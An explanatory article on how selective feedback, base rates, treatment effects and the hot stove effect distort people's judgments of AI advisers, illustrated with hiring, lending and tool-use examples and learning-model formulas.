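# Selective feedback and the hot stove effect in reliance on AI advice

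## Which outcomes a user of AI advice gets to see

Selective feedback is outcome information that people receive for only some choices, depending on what they chose. It matters for the use of AI because people judge an adviser largely by how its advice turned out, and their own decisions determine which results they see. For example, a recruiter uses an AI system to screen 200 applicants and hires 20 of them. A year later, she knows how those 20 perform, but neither she nor the firm that sold her the system knows how the other 180 would have performed. If 16 of the 20 do well, she may credit the software, though 20 applicants chosen at random might have done as well. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment and choice, used the same hiring problem to explain why people can learn poorly from experience, since an employer cannot observe how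 rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

With full feedback, the recruiter would learn the outcome for every case, whatever she chose. She would have to hire all 200 applicants to get it. Tracking the rejected applicants into jobs elsewhere is a weak substitute, since a person who fails at one company may thrive at another. For each rejected applicant, she lacks the foregone outcome, which is what would have happened under the option not taken. Each hire has a foregone outcome too, because she never learns how the runner-up would have done in the same post.

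### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude about the AI, and reliance is acting on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same distinction. It describes trust as subjective and general, and reliance as behaviour that can be observed each time a user accepts or rejects a recommendation. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. A person may trust a system highly because its answers match her opinions, even though she has never assessed it. Another may think poorly of a system but have to use it anyway.

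The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI and complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and bad mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, because a student stuck on a problem at two in the morning had nobody else to ask. They had high trust in human experts but seldom consulted them.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters because what users learn about an AI system depends on how much they rely on it. A sceptical student who works through AI answers every night, and later finds out which were right, sees far more of the system's strengths and faults than an admirer who seldom uses it. Those outcomes change her trust, which has some influence on whether she relies on the system next time. A wrong belief about the system can persist if it leads a user to behave in ways that produce no evidence against it.

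Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can count both in an experiment because they know the correct answers. A user at work doesn't have those answers, so she can count only the errors revealed by the outcomes she sees.

### Five feedback structures

Uses of AI advice fall into roughly five structures.

| Outcomes reach the user for | Example | What the user does not learn |
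|---|---|---|
| All cases | A forecast of rain or of a share price | Nothing is missing |
| Followed advice only | An app recommends a restaurant | How the meal would have been at the places she skipped |
| Cases where the user acts, whatever the AI recommended | A biopsy, a loan, a hire | What the patient without a biopsy had; whether the declined borrower would have repaid |
| Answers the user checks | A chatbot supplies a date or a legal citation | Errors in the answers she left unchecked |
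| No cases | A chatbot argues for one answer to a puzzle, and the solution never comes out | Whether any of the advice was right |

Whether feedback depends on following the advice or on acting makes no difference when the AI recommends acting. A diner who follows the app's recommendation learns about the meal, and a loan officer who follows a recommendation to lend learns whether the borrower repays. But when the AI recommends against acting, a user who gets feedback only by acting has to overrule the AI to get it. A bank that follows advice to decline an applicant doesn't learn whether the advice was sound, because there is no loan to repay. If it lends anyway, it finds out in a year or two.

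Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, and the AI recommends lending to 60 applicants and declining 40. She lends to 50 of the 60 and, against the advice, to 10 of the 40. She has followed the advice 80 times, in 50 loans and 30 refusals, and overruled it 20 times, in 10 loans and 10 refusals. She sees an outcome only when she lends, whether or not she followed the advice, so she sees 60 outcomes, 50 from loans the AI recommended and 10 from loans it recommended against. She doesn't find out whether the 30 applicants she refused on the AI's advice, or the 10 she refused against it, would have repaid.

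She can judge the AI's "decline" recommendations only by those 10 loans. If 7 of the 10 borrowers repay, she learns that seven of the recommendations were bad. She cannot assume that the same share of the other 30 would have repaid, because she lent to the 10 who looked best to her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The loan officer also sees only some of her own errors. She finds out about the bad loans she made, whether she accepted a wrong recommendation to lend (over-reliance) or overrode a right recommendation to decline (under-reliance). She doesn't find out about the good customers she turned away, whether she followed the AI or overruled it. Even a careful tally of defaults would therefore include some errors of each kind but miss every good customer she rejected. With the restaurant app, the hidden errors are all cases of under-reliance, because they are good recommendations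 that the diner ignored.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, presents a mathematical model of a decision maker, such as a doctor, who supervises a machine through a long series of cases. She finds out whether the machine's recommendation was correct only when she acts, for instance by ordering a biopsy, and the two researchers call this verification bias.

In the model, the doctor's opinion of the machine affects what she can learn about it. If she doubts it enough to go by her own reading, she biopsies the patients who worry her, including some the machine cleared. This gives her evidence on both its positive and negative calls, but only for those patients. Once she trusts the machine enough to let it overrule her, she biopsies only the patients it flags, and she gets no evidence on its negative calls while that trust lasts. Unlike the doubting doctor, a diner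 who doubts the restaurant app and eats elsewhere gets no evidence at all.

### Checked answers and missing answers

A chatbot's answer to a factual question is right or wrong whatever the user does with it, but finding out which takes separate effort, such as opening the statute, phoning the office or redoing the sum. Using the answer may not reveal an error, and a wrong date in a company report can go unnoticed for years. Two people who get identical answers from the same chatbot can form quite different views of its accuracy, depending on how much they check and which answers they choose to check. A user who mainly checks answers that seem odd to her will catch the strange-looking errors and miss the plausible ones.

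In some settings, users never learn the outcome, however diligent they are. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people in that position learn about an AI assistant. They wrote two-option questions on science, logic and probability, hard enough that a trial group of 90 students averaged 47 percent, slightly below chance. Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant in text chats. In the first four chats, the assistant argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong answer, or twice for each, depending on the condition.

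Participants who saw the correct answer after each chat learned to tell the assistants apart. An assistant with a record of right answers persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one with a record of wrong answers 21 percent. Participants who never saw the correct answers did not learn to tell them apart. The consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the consistently right one 38 percent, a pair of results that Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. Four wrong answers in a row did not reduce an assistant's influence when participants got no feedback, but cut it by more than half when they did. The experiment covered only five chats, so it does not rule out that people without feedback would notice a difference after fifty.

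People can sometimes recognize a poor adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did so, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. A user who knows the subject can compare the advice with her own opinion, but this shows only whether the two agree, so she will miss mistakes that she and the AI share. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which participants received AI recommendations and no explicit feedback, found no learning over time in the group as a whole. How participants revised their views depended in part on whether the advice confirmed or contradicted what they already thought.

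Most laboratory studies of AI advice have not shown participants how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI help, of which only 6, or 5 percent, gave participants outcome feedback. The paper argues that the pessimistic view of how well people and AI work together may come from studies that gave people little chance to learn. The results of Jones and colleagues support that explanation, at least for telling a very good adviser from a very bad one. They are less reassuring about everyday use, where users aren't given the correct answers after each chat.

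### When the problem does not arise

Forecasts of public events are largely free of selective feedback, because people can see the outcome whether or not they acted on the forecast. Someone who ignores a forecast of rain still learns whether it rained. An investor who rejects an AI system's copper price predictions for a year can later count how many were right. A recruiter can't do the same for the applicants she rejected, because she never sees how they would have performed in the job.

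Users who ignore a weather forecast can still check it against the weather, but only if they know what the forecast was. People who have deleted the weather app see whether it rains but have no prediction to compare with the result. The check also requires that the user's decision not affect the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. If good service raises tips, the customers he favours will tip well and those he neglects will tip badly, even if he can't tell who is generous. He sees every table's tip, but not the foregone outcome he needs, which is what a neglected customer would have tipped after good service. Software that told him whom to favour would look accurate for the same reason.

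### Two ways for the evidence to stop

A user can stop getting evidence about an AI adviser by abandoning it or by accepting its answers uncritically. One user gets a few bad answers, stops consulting the tool, and never sees its later performance, including that of improved versions. Another gets a few good answers, stops checking, and no longer notices the errors. Neither collects the evidence that could change their mind, so the first tends to underrate the tool and the second to overrate it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that both biases arise for a learner who averages the results she has seen. Her average will on expectation fall below the true value if she gathers more results after a good start than after a bad one, and above it if she gathers fewer. Cutting back on a tool after bad answers fits the first pattern, and checking less after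 good answers fits the second.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) used a formal model to show how people who see outcomes only for the cases they accepted can acquire and keep an illusion of validity, which is more confidence in a judgment than its predictive power justifies. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating whatever has succeeded so far biases learners against options that at first look worse than they are. They named this the hot stove effect.

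## Why a high success rate on followed advice can mislead

By the 1970s, psychologists had plenty of evidence that expert judgment was often poor. Studies in clinical settings had found that predictions had little or no relation to what later happened, yet people stayed confident in their judgment. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 paper, *Confidence in Judgment*, tried to explain this confidence. Part of the explanation is that people often work in settings where most of the cases they accept would have turned out well anyway. They see the successes and credit their own judgment, much as the recruiter with 16 good hires out of 20 might credit her software.

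### The four cells

The argument starts from a decision with two cutoffs. The decision maker scores each case and accepts those above the first cutoff, and a case counts as a success if its outcome is above the second. For example, an employer might hire the applicants an AI system scores highest, and count a hire as a success if her performance rating after a year is high enough.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, that 700 of them would do the job well, and that the AI recommends 300. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that would turn out well, is 70 percent. Suppose also that the AI has no predictive power, so its scores are no better than random numbers. The two cutoffs then divide the applicants into four cells, which on average would look like this:

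| | Succeeds, or would have | Fails, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (300) | 210 | 90 |
| Rejected (700) | 490 | 210 |

The employer hires all 300 and sees only the top row. Seven in ten of her hires do well, so she may well conclude that the software is good at spotting talent. But 490 of the 700 people she turned away, also seven in ten, would have done well too, so she could have expected the same result from picking 300 applicants at random.

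To find out whether the AI predicts success, the employer would have to compare the success rates of accepted and rejected applicants, which requires all four cells. The top row alone is consistent with almost any AI. If none of the 700 rejected applicants would have succeeded, the AI recommended every applicant who would succeed, and the correlation between its recommendation and success is 0.79 (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). If all 700 would have succeeded, the AI did worse than chance, and the correlation is −0.48. In both cases, the employer's records show 210 successes and 90 failures.

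More experience of the same kind does not help her, because after 30,000 hires she would still see a success rate of about 70 percent and know nothing about the people she rejected. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses hiring as an example of a "wicked" environment, where the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they want to judge. In a "kind" environment the two match, apart from random error, and feedback is accurate and plentiful.

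### Where the illusion of validity comes from

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, introduced the term "illusion of validity" and traced it to the information people have before they predict. People feel surer of a prediction when the pieces of information agree, even if the agreement makes the information less useful.

In one of their experiments, participants predicted students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The researchers told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions because its second test adds new information, while the second test in a correlated pair mostly repeats the first. Participants were nevertheless more confident when predicting from the correlated pair.

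People can know about this problem and still fail to correct for it. Kahneman and Tversky describe Israeli army officers who assessed candidates for officer training. The officers knew of research that put the correlation between their predictions and later results at only about 0.2 to 0.4, yet they predicted top grades exactly as often as trainees earned them. If they had allowed for such weak accuracy, they would have kept most predictions closer to the average.

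Participants in these experiments got no feedback on outcomes, so the results don't show whether experience would have lowered their confidence. Einhorn and Hogarth found that the outcomes people see can sustain the illusion. Likewise, a user of AI may start out too confident because the AI's reasons fit together well, and stay too confident because most of the advice she follows works out.

### What determines the hit rate

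The positive hit rate is the share of accepted cases that turn out well, or 210 out of 300 in the example. It depends on the base rate, on the correlation between judgment and outcome, and on the selection ratio, which is the share of cases the user accepts (30 percent here). For a table with four cells, the relation is exact:

positive hit rate = B + r × √(B × (1 − B)) × √((1 − S) / S)

B is the base rate, S is the selection ratio, and r is the correlation between being accepted and succeeding. If the AI has no predictive power, r and the second part of the formula are both zero, so the hit rate equals the base rate whatever share of cases the user accepts. The user sees the total hit rate but not the second part, which is the only part that reflects the AI's skill.

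The table below gives the hit rates for a user who accepts 300 of 1,000 cases, first with an AI that has no predictive power and then with one whose advice has a correlation of 0.2 with success.

| Base rate | Hit rate with no predictive power | Hit rate with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 44% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% |

At any given base rate, the better AI has the higher hit rate, but comparing hit rates across different base rates can mislead. An employer with a strong pool of applicants and a worthless AI sees 70 percent of her hires succeed. Another employer, with a weaker pool and a useful AI, sees 65 percent or 44 percent succeed. If the two compared their hit rates, they would probably both buy the worthless AI. A user who gives easy work to one AI and hard work to another can misrank them in the same way.

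The selection ratio, the share of applicants hired, can also make the hit rate misleading if the AI has some skill. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would succeed, and an AI ranks them all. In the top hundred, 68 would succeed, in the next hundred 64, and so on down in steps of four to 32 in the lowest hundred. An employer using this AI gets a hit rate of 68 percent if she hires the top 100, 60 percent if she hires the top 500, and 52 percent if she hires the top 900. A firm that starts hiring more people from the same pool may therefore think its software has got worse. A firm with many applicants for each post will also get a higher hit rate from the same AI than a firm that must hire nearly everyone.

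### When following the advice produces the success

In the examples so far, the successful hires would have succeeded under any employer's software. Being hired can also cause success, because firms train and encourage the people they hire. Einhorn and Hogarth call this a treatment effect. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of new employees who get excellent mentors and then perform better than they otherwise would have.

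Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 applicants with the powerless AI and the base rate of 70 percent, mentoring raises the success rate among hires to 85 percent. Now 255 of the 300 do well. Even if the employer knows that 70 percent of applicants succeed without a mentor, she could wrongly credit the AI for the 15-point difference. Suppose she also traced all 700 rejected applicants and found that 490 had succeeded in similar jobs without mentors. She would then have all four cells, and they would show a correlation of about 0.16 between the AI's recommendations and success, produced entirely by the mentoring. Filling in the missing outcomes does not help if the accepted cases also got better treatment.

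A waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers can be misled even though he sees every tip, because his service affects how customers tip. Suppose his guesses are no better than chance, and that 80 percent of customers tip well after good service and 40 percent after poor service. He serves 50 customers well because he expects good tips from them, and neglects another 50. The first group leaves 40 good tips and the second leaves 20, so his guesses look accurate.

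In their 1981 review, Einhorn and Hogarth propose an experiment that would show whether the waiter can predict who tips well. He could give poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of those he expects to tip badly. If his guesses are worthless, well-served customers will tip equally well in both groups. In that case, swapping the service of ten customers from each group would cost him nothing on average, because he would lose four good tips from one group and gain four from the other. He risks losing income only if he can pick out the generous customers, but he believes he can, so the experiment looks expensive to him. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people in his position would choose to find out whether their predictions work, even if they understood the problem.

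Predictions can also bring about bad outcomes. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the tongue was the best guide, so he felt his patients' tongues before giving his verdict. The patients he expected to develop typhoid always did, because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

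Acting on an AI prediction can also make it look wrong. If a high risk score leads a doctor to treat a patient early, the disease may never develop, and a good warning will look like a false alarm. A hospital that rated its software by how many flagged patients fell ill would give it a lower rating when its warnings helped prevent illness.

In computer science, performative prediction is the study of models that change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines this with the problem of missing outcomes. In its setup, a lender deploys a model and applicants respond, for instance by improving their finances or presenting them differently. The model scores everyone, but the lender sees repayment only for applicants who score above the cutoff, and then retrains the model on the latest data. Valdrighi and colleagues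 prove that retraining on the accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

Their proof uses a simple case that can be pictured as lending. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and one in ten to another, and the model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours the smaller group. At zero, it gives everyone the same score and the lender accepts them all. At any higher setting, the lender accepts only the smaller group. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. The lender now has a success rate of 100 percent but turns away nine-tenths of the applicants who would have repaid. With repayment data on everyone, retraining would have returned the number to zero.

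The predictions in this example do not change anyone's behaviour, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The example is a worst case built for a proof, and its model is too crude to give both groups a high score at once, so it is weak evidence of how often real lending models go this far wrong. But it does show that software retrained on accepted cases can go wrong in the same way as human learners. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a statistical correction, which requires limits on how likely the rejected applicants were to repay.

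### How confidence grows

Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 model combines these influences on outcomes with an account of how people become confident. Confidence depends on how many positive and negative outcomes a person has experienced and how important each kind is to her. The model's use of counts fits experiments by the psychologist William Estes, in which people who watched simulated opinion polls remembered how often something had happened, not how probable it was. Judging probability also requires keeping track of the times the event did not happen, which takes more attention and memory.

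Suppose the employer adds one point to her confidence in the AI for each successful hire and subtracts one for each failure. If the AI has no predictive power and the base rate is 70 percent, she has 21 successes and 9 failures after 30 hires, for a score of 12. After 300 hires the score is 120, so her confidence has grown tenfold, although she knows no more than before about whether the AI can predict anything.

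A failure may affect confidence more than a success does. A loan that defaults usually loses more than a repaid loan earns, and a disastrous hire is hard to forget. In this example, a failure would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as a success before the employer's confidence fell, and at a base rate of 90 percent, more than nine times as much. People can also give failures less weight by blaming them on bad luck, and then even a mediocre success rate will raise their confidence.

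The same rule also underrates useful software when the base rate is low. If the base rate is 30 percent, an AI with a correlation of 0.2 produces 132 successes and 168 failures among 300 hires. With equal weights the score is −36, so the employer loses confidence in the AI even though its picks succeed almost one and a half times as often as random picks would.

Einhorn and Hogarth ran their model with different combinations of base rate, selection ratio, treatment effects and validity, and found that the illusion could arise and last under a wide range of conditions. The model's results show that ordinary working conditions are enough to produce overconfidence, but they can't show how common it is among real employers or doctors.

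A good outcome also doesn't show what produced it. Einhorn and Hogarth discuss a shopper who buys many products by the same rule and is happy with them. Her satisfaction might strengthen her faith in the rule, her habit of buying those particular products, or both. Similarly, when an employer uses an AI score and then interviews the finalists herself, a successful hire could raise her opinion of the software or of her own interviewing. Einhorn coined the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" for tasks in which good results fail to correct poor judgment, or even make it worse, because the person misunderstands how the task works.

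People could counter this by looking for evidence against their beliefs, but they seldom do. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments on this tendency and report that most attempts to change it had failed, though one had some success. They ask how many people test their political views by reading newspapers that oppose them. An employer who could easily find out how her rejected applicants are doing may never think to ask. She may also assume they did badly, a habit psychologists call constructivist coding.

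### When a hit rate is informative

Sometimes the hit rate is all the user needs. If the employer only wants to know whether her new hires are good enough to run the business, the 70 percent hit rate is enough. To decide whether to renew the software contract, she also needs something to compare that rate with, because choosing applicants by lottery might have supplied equally good people for free.

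The most direct comparison is between the success rate of the AI's choices and a known base rate. If 40 percent of all applicants would succeed and 70 percent of the AI's choices do, then either the AI has some skill or the firm is treating its hires unusually well. The recruiter also needs enough cases. She saw 16 of her 20 hires do well, a success rate of 80 percent, but with a base rate of 70 percent, an AI with no skill would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. With 300 hires, it would reach 80 percent less than once in 5,000 tries.

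Base rates can be hard to find. The success rate of last year's hires can't serve as one, because the firm selected those people too. It can still show whether the AI is better than the old method, as long as the applicants and their training have stayed the same. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who doesn't realize that the best candidates have disappeared from the applicant pool because the local university has lowered its admission standards. If such a manager used AI advice and her hit rate fell, she might blame the AI.

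People who know the base rate may still fail to use it. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality descriptions. They told one group that the people described came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. When asked how likely each person was to be an engineer, the first group averaged 50 percent and the second 55 percent. One description contained nothing relevant to the person's profession, so the right answers were 30 and 70 percent, but the typical answer in both groups was 50. Participants used the base rate correctly only when they had no description. They were judging individuals, not an adviser, so the comparison with AI users is loose. Still, an employer who remembers several impressive hires could easily forget that most applicants would have done well.

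Knowing that the base rate is low can be enough to judge an AI's advice, even if the user doesn't know the exact rate. Suppose an AI picks chemical compounds to test as antibiotics, and no more than 2 percent of the compounds in the collection work. If 30 percent of its choices work over a few hundred tests, luck is not a plausible explanation. Even a 10 percent hit rate would be at least five times the rate expected from random picks. But a researcher who only counted successes and failures would see nine failures for every success and might give up on a very useful tool.

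The employer could also create a comparison group by hiring 50 of the 700 rejected applicants at random and giving them the same training and mentors as everyone else. Suppose that, with mentoring, 85 percent of the AI's choices succeed. If about 42 of the 50 also succeed, she has good reason to think the AI adds little. If only 20 do, the AI can tell good applicants from bad ones, but she has made 30 bad hires to find that out.

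## Why an early bad impression lasts longer than an early good one

The employer in the hiring examples keeps using her software, so she keeps collecting results. Many people instead let their first few results decide whether they continue at all. Researchers call this adaptive sampling, which means that past results determine how much more a person tries an option. A user who overrates a tool keeps using it and discovers its faults, while a user who underrates it stops and never sees the results that could correct her impression.

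Denrell and March named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one (quoted in Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019, *Information sampling, judgment and the environment*). *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives a more ordinary example. Someone who happens to hear a boring talk at a good lecture series may stay away and go on thinking the series is boring, while someone who hears an outstanding talk at a dull series will come back and soon learn that it is dull.

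### Three tries with a good tool and a bad one

Suppose an AI tool gets 70 percent of tasks right, and 1,000 new users each try it three times. Each user assumes the tool's accuracy equals the success rate she has seen. She stays if at least two tries succeed, and otherwise quits for good.

The chance of three failures is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, and the chance of exactly one success is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9 percent. So 216 of the 1,000 users quit. Of these, 27 think the tool is never right and 189 think it is right a third of the time, so their average estimate is 29 percent. The 784 who stay have seen two or three successes, and their average estimate is 81 percent.

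At this point the 1,000 users' overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so their average estimate is exactly right, at 70 percent. Then the 784 who keep using the tool check its answers and learn that it is right 70 percent of the time. The 216 who stop using it keep their estimates, which average 29 percent. The average across all 1,000 therefore settles at about 61 percent, although nobody miscounted or misremembered anything.

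The same rule applied to a tool that is right only 30 percent of the time gives these results:

| | Tool right 70% of the time | Tool right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Users who quit | 216 | 784 |
| Average estimate of those who quit | 29% | 19% |
| Users who stay | 784 | 216 |
| Their average estimate after three tries | 81% | 71% |
| Their estimate after long use | 70% | 30% |
| Final average over all 1,000 users | 61% | 21% |

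After the first three tries, 216 people have the wrong impression of each tool. Those who wrongly stay with the bad tool find out how bad it is as they keep using it, but those who wrongly leave the good one learn nothing more about it. They continue to believe that its accuracy is about 29 percent, which is very close to the bad tool's actual accuracy.

### How the model works

A rule of quitting for good after three tries is cruder than most people's behaviour. Denrell and March studied a learner who chooses repeatedly between options and adjusts her opinion a little after each result. The learning rule is:

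new estimate = old estimate + b × (latest result − old estimate)

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest result. She sees a result only for the option she chose, so her estimate of the other option does not change.

The learner also needs a choice rule. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell worked out the consequences mathematically. The standard version of the choice rule, for a user deciding between an AI tool and doing a task herself, is:

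chance of choosing the tool = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (estimate for the tool − estimate for own work)))

Here s is her sensitivity to the difference between the estimates. If s is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she nearly always picks whichever option looks better. A low s therefore means more exploration, which is trying an option to learn about it.

Toyokawa and colleagues (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, use Denrell's set-up with a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky option that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In this example, the safe option is the user's own work, the risky option is the AI tool, b is 0.5 and s is 3. If the user starts with a correct estimate of 1.5 for the tool, she has an 82 percent chance of choosing it.

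If her first result is a lucky 3, her estimate rises to 2.25 and her chance of using the tool on the next task is 98 percent. She will almost certainly get another result soon, and it will probably lower her estimate. If her first result is an equally unlucky 0, her estimate falls to 0.75 and her chance of using the tool falls to 32 percent. She will wait about three tasks on average before she tries it again, and her estimate will not change until she does. A second 0 would lower her estimate to 0.375 and lengthen the average wait to between seven and eight tasks.

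Over a long period, these waits add up. The two rules together imply that the share of tasks she gives to the tool will settle at:

1 / (1 + e^(−s × d + s² × σ² × b / (2 × (2 − b))))

Here d is the tool's average advantage over her own work, and σ is the standard deviation of the tool's results. With b at 0.5 and s at 3, she ends up using the tool for exactly half her tasks, even though it is 50 percent better on average. If the tool were only as good as her own work (d = 0), she would use it for 18 percent of her tasks.

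Neither rule includes a preference for safety, and she would be happy with a variable option if she knew its average. She would still probably seem risk-averse to anyone watching, because the tool's results vary and a run of bad ones will eventually make her stop using it. Her own work gives the same result every time, so she can't underrate it for long. Denrell and March use this mechanism to explain a good deal of behaviour that others had attributed to risk aversion or resistance to change.

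They found the same bias against new options. A new option can look worse at first than it is, partly because people need practice using it. Suppose users get good results from an AI tool 40 percent of the time while they are learning how to phrase requests, and 80 percent of the time later. Under the three-try rule, 648 of 1,000 beginners would quit, compared with 104 if they started with the skill they would eventually acquire.

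The effect on risk taking can reverse when bad results are rare and severe. Denrell's 2007 analysis shows that a learner can come to prefer the risky option if its results are negatively skewed, meaning that most are a little above average and a few are far below it. An AI tool that saves some time on 95 percent of tasks and makes a serious mistake on the other 5 percent has this pattern. After ten tasks, about 60 percent of its users have not yet seen a serious mistake and have good reason to think well of the tool.

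Laboratory evidence on how strongly the hot stove effect influences people is mixed. Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not become risk averse when payoffs kept changing (*Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*), while Fujikawa found a stronger effect than earlier experiments had (*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, 2009).

### Slower learning and more exploration

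Denrell showed that a learner facing these two options will end up preferring the safe one if and only if b × (s + 1) is greater than 2. A learner who gives less weight to each new result, or who explores more, can therefore escape the bias. The user in the example is on the boundary of this condition. The table gives the long-run share of tasks for which she chooses the better but riskier tool.

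| Weight on the latest result (b) | s = 1 (much exploration) | s = 3 | s = 5 (little exploration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 78% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 18% | 0.3% |

Exploration matters a great deal for the fast learner in the bottom row. Her opinion swings so widely that if she always acts on it, she almost never uses the tool. Exploration does more harm than good for the slow learner in the top row, because her estimate stays close to the truth and choosing at random mostly means choosing the worse option.

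*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of how organizations search for good practices, reached a similar result with many more options. Each simulated organization chose among 100 options over 100 periods, and each choice either succeeded or failed. Slow learners that always took the option they currently rated highest did best, earning about 21 percent less than the best option would have. Slow learners that explored a great deal did worst, earning about 44 percent less. The fastest learners earned about 32 percent less, however much they explored. The successful slow learners tried only seven or eight options, but once they found a good one, they kept choosing it despite occasional failures.

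That study found moderate exploration useful when the organizations averaged all their results. An average moves a lot after the first few results and very little after the fiftieth, so an organization that forms a wrong idea early is slow to drop it. This matters for the three-try example because users there also average what they have seen.

Denrell and March point out that a learner who is slow to give up on good options is also slow to give up on bad ones. Suppose the 1,000 users of the 70 percent tool each tried it seven times and quit unless at least four tries succeeded. Only 126 would leave, compared with 216 under the three-try rule. But 1,000 users of the 30 percent tool would each make four more tries, and together they would get about 2,800 more wrong answers.

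### Two tools, and tools other people use

When a user divides her tasks between two variable tools, she tends to underrate both. Le Mens and colleagues derived a formula for this case, using the same learning rule and choice rule. The average underestimate of each tool comes to:

s × σ² × b / (2 − b) × the share of tasks that go to the other tool

In the simulations, one option was worth 2 on average and the other 2.5, both with a variance of 4, and b was 0.5. If s is 1 and nothing else affects her choice, the user gives the weaker tool 38 percent of her tasks and rates it at 1.17. She gives the stronger one 62 percent and rates it at 2.00. She ranks them correctly but underrates both, especially the one she uses less.

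Suppose everyone in her office uses the weaker tool, so she uses it for 82 percent of her tasks, partly for convenience. Its rating rises to 1.76 because she can't avoid it after a bad result, and further use corrects her low opinions. The stronger tool's rating drops to 1.41, so she wrongly rates it below the weaker one. A popular product can get better ratings than a superior rival purely because people go back to it after they are disappointed.

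This depends on which users popularity brings back. If it mainly brings back users who already like the tool, it corrects overestimates and can lower the average rating. Le Mens and colleagues checked which guests popularity brings back, using loyalty-programme data from a chain of more than 4,500 hotels. Popularity mainly increased repeat stays among guests who had given low satisfaction scores, and in that case the model predicts better ratings for popular hotels.

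A bad impression can also spread to tasks the user has never tried. Rich and Gureckis simulated a learner that chose whether to approach or avoid items with four features. Approaching an item that had both of two particular features lost the learner 5 points, and approaching any other item earned 1 point. The same item always gave the same result, so luck played no part. A learner that saw results only for the items it approached, and that shifted its attention to the features that seemed to matter, often came to avoid every item with one of the two features, including good ones.

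Similarly, a user whose AI tool fails on long documents in Portuguese may conclude that it can't handle long documents, stop giving it any, and never learn that it does well with long documents in English. In the simulation, a learner that received the same number of results, but for items picked at random, developed no lasting bias, so the bias came from which results were missing.

### When a bad impression only reduces use

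People often cut back on a disappointing tool without dropping it. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 2020, that the bias remains in this case. His learner tries an option k times and averages the results. If the average is above some cutoff c, she tries it h more times, and otherwise l more times. Then she averages everything she has seen. The results follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Her final average will on expectation be:

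−σ × √k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)) × e^(−c² × k / (2σ²))

In Denrell's example, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive or once more if it is negative. When the option's true value is zero and its results have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of learners end with an average below zero, even though everyone continues after the first two trials.

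A learner whose first two results average +1 collects ten more, which are expected to average zero. Her first two make up only 2 of her 12 results, so her final average will be about 2/12, or 0.17. A learner whose first two results average −1 collects only one more, so her final average will be about −2/3, or −0.67. The bad start lasts longer because fewer later results dilute it. The first average is typically 0.56 from zero, not 1, so the expected final averages are about +0.09 after a good start and −0.38 after a bad one. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the overall expected average is the midpoint of these two, which is −0.141 when calculated from unrounded values.

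The formula also explains why the bias is largest for the most variable tools. If the standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, first averages land five times as far from the truth in both directions. Later results still dilute the high averages but mostly not the low ones, so the bias is also five times as large, at −0.705. Although the typical underestimate is larger, the share of learners who end up below zero hardly changes, at 58.3 percent.

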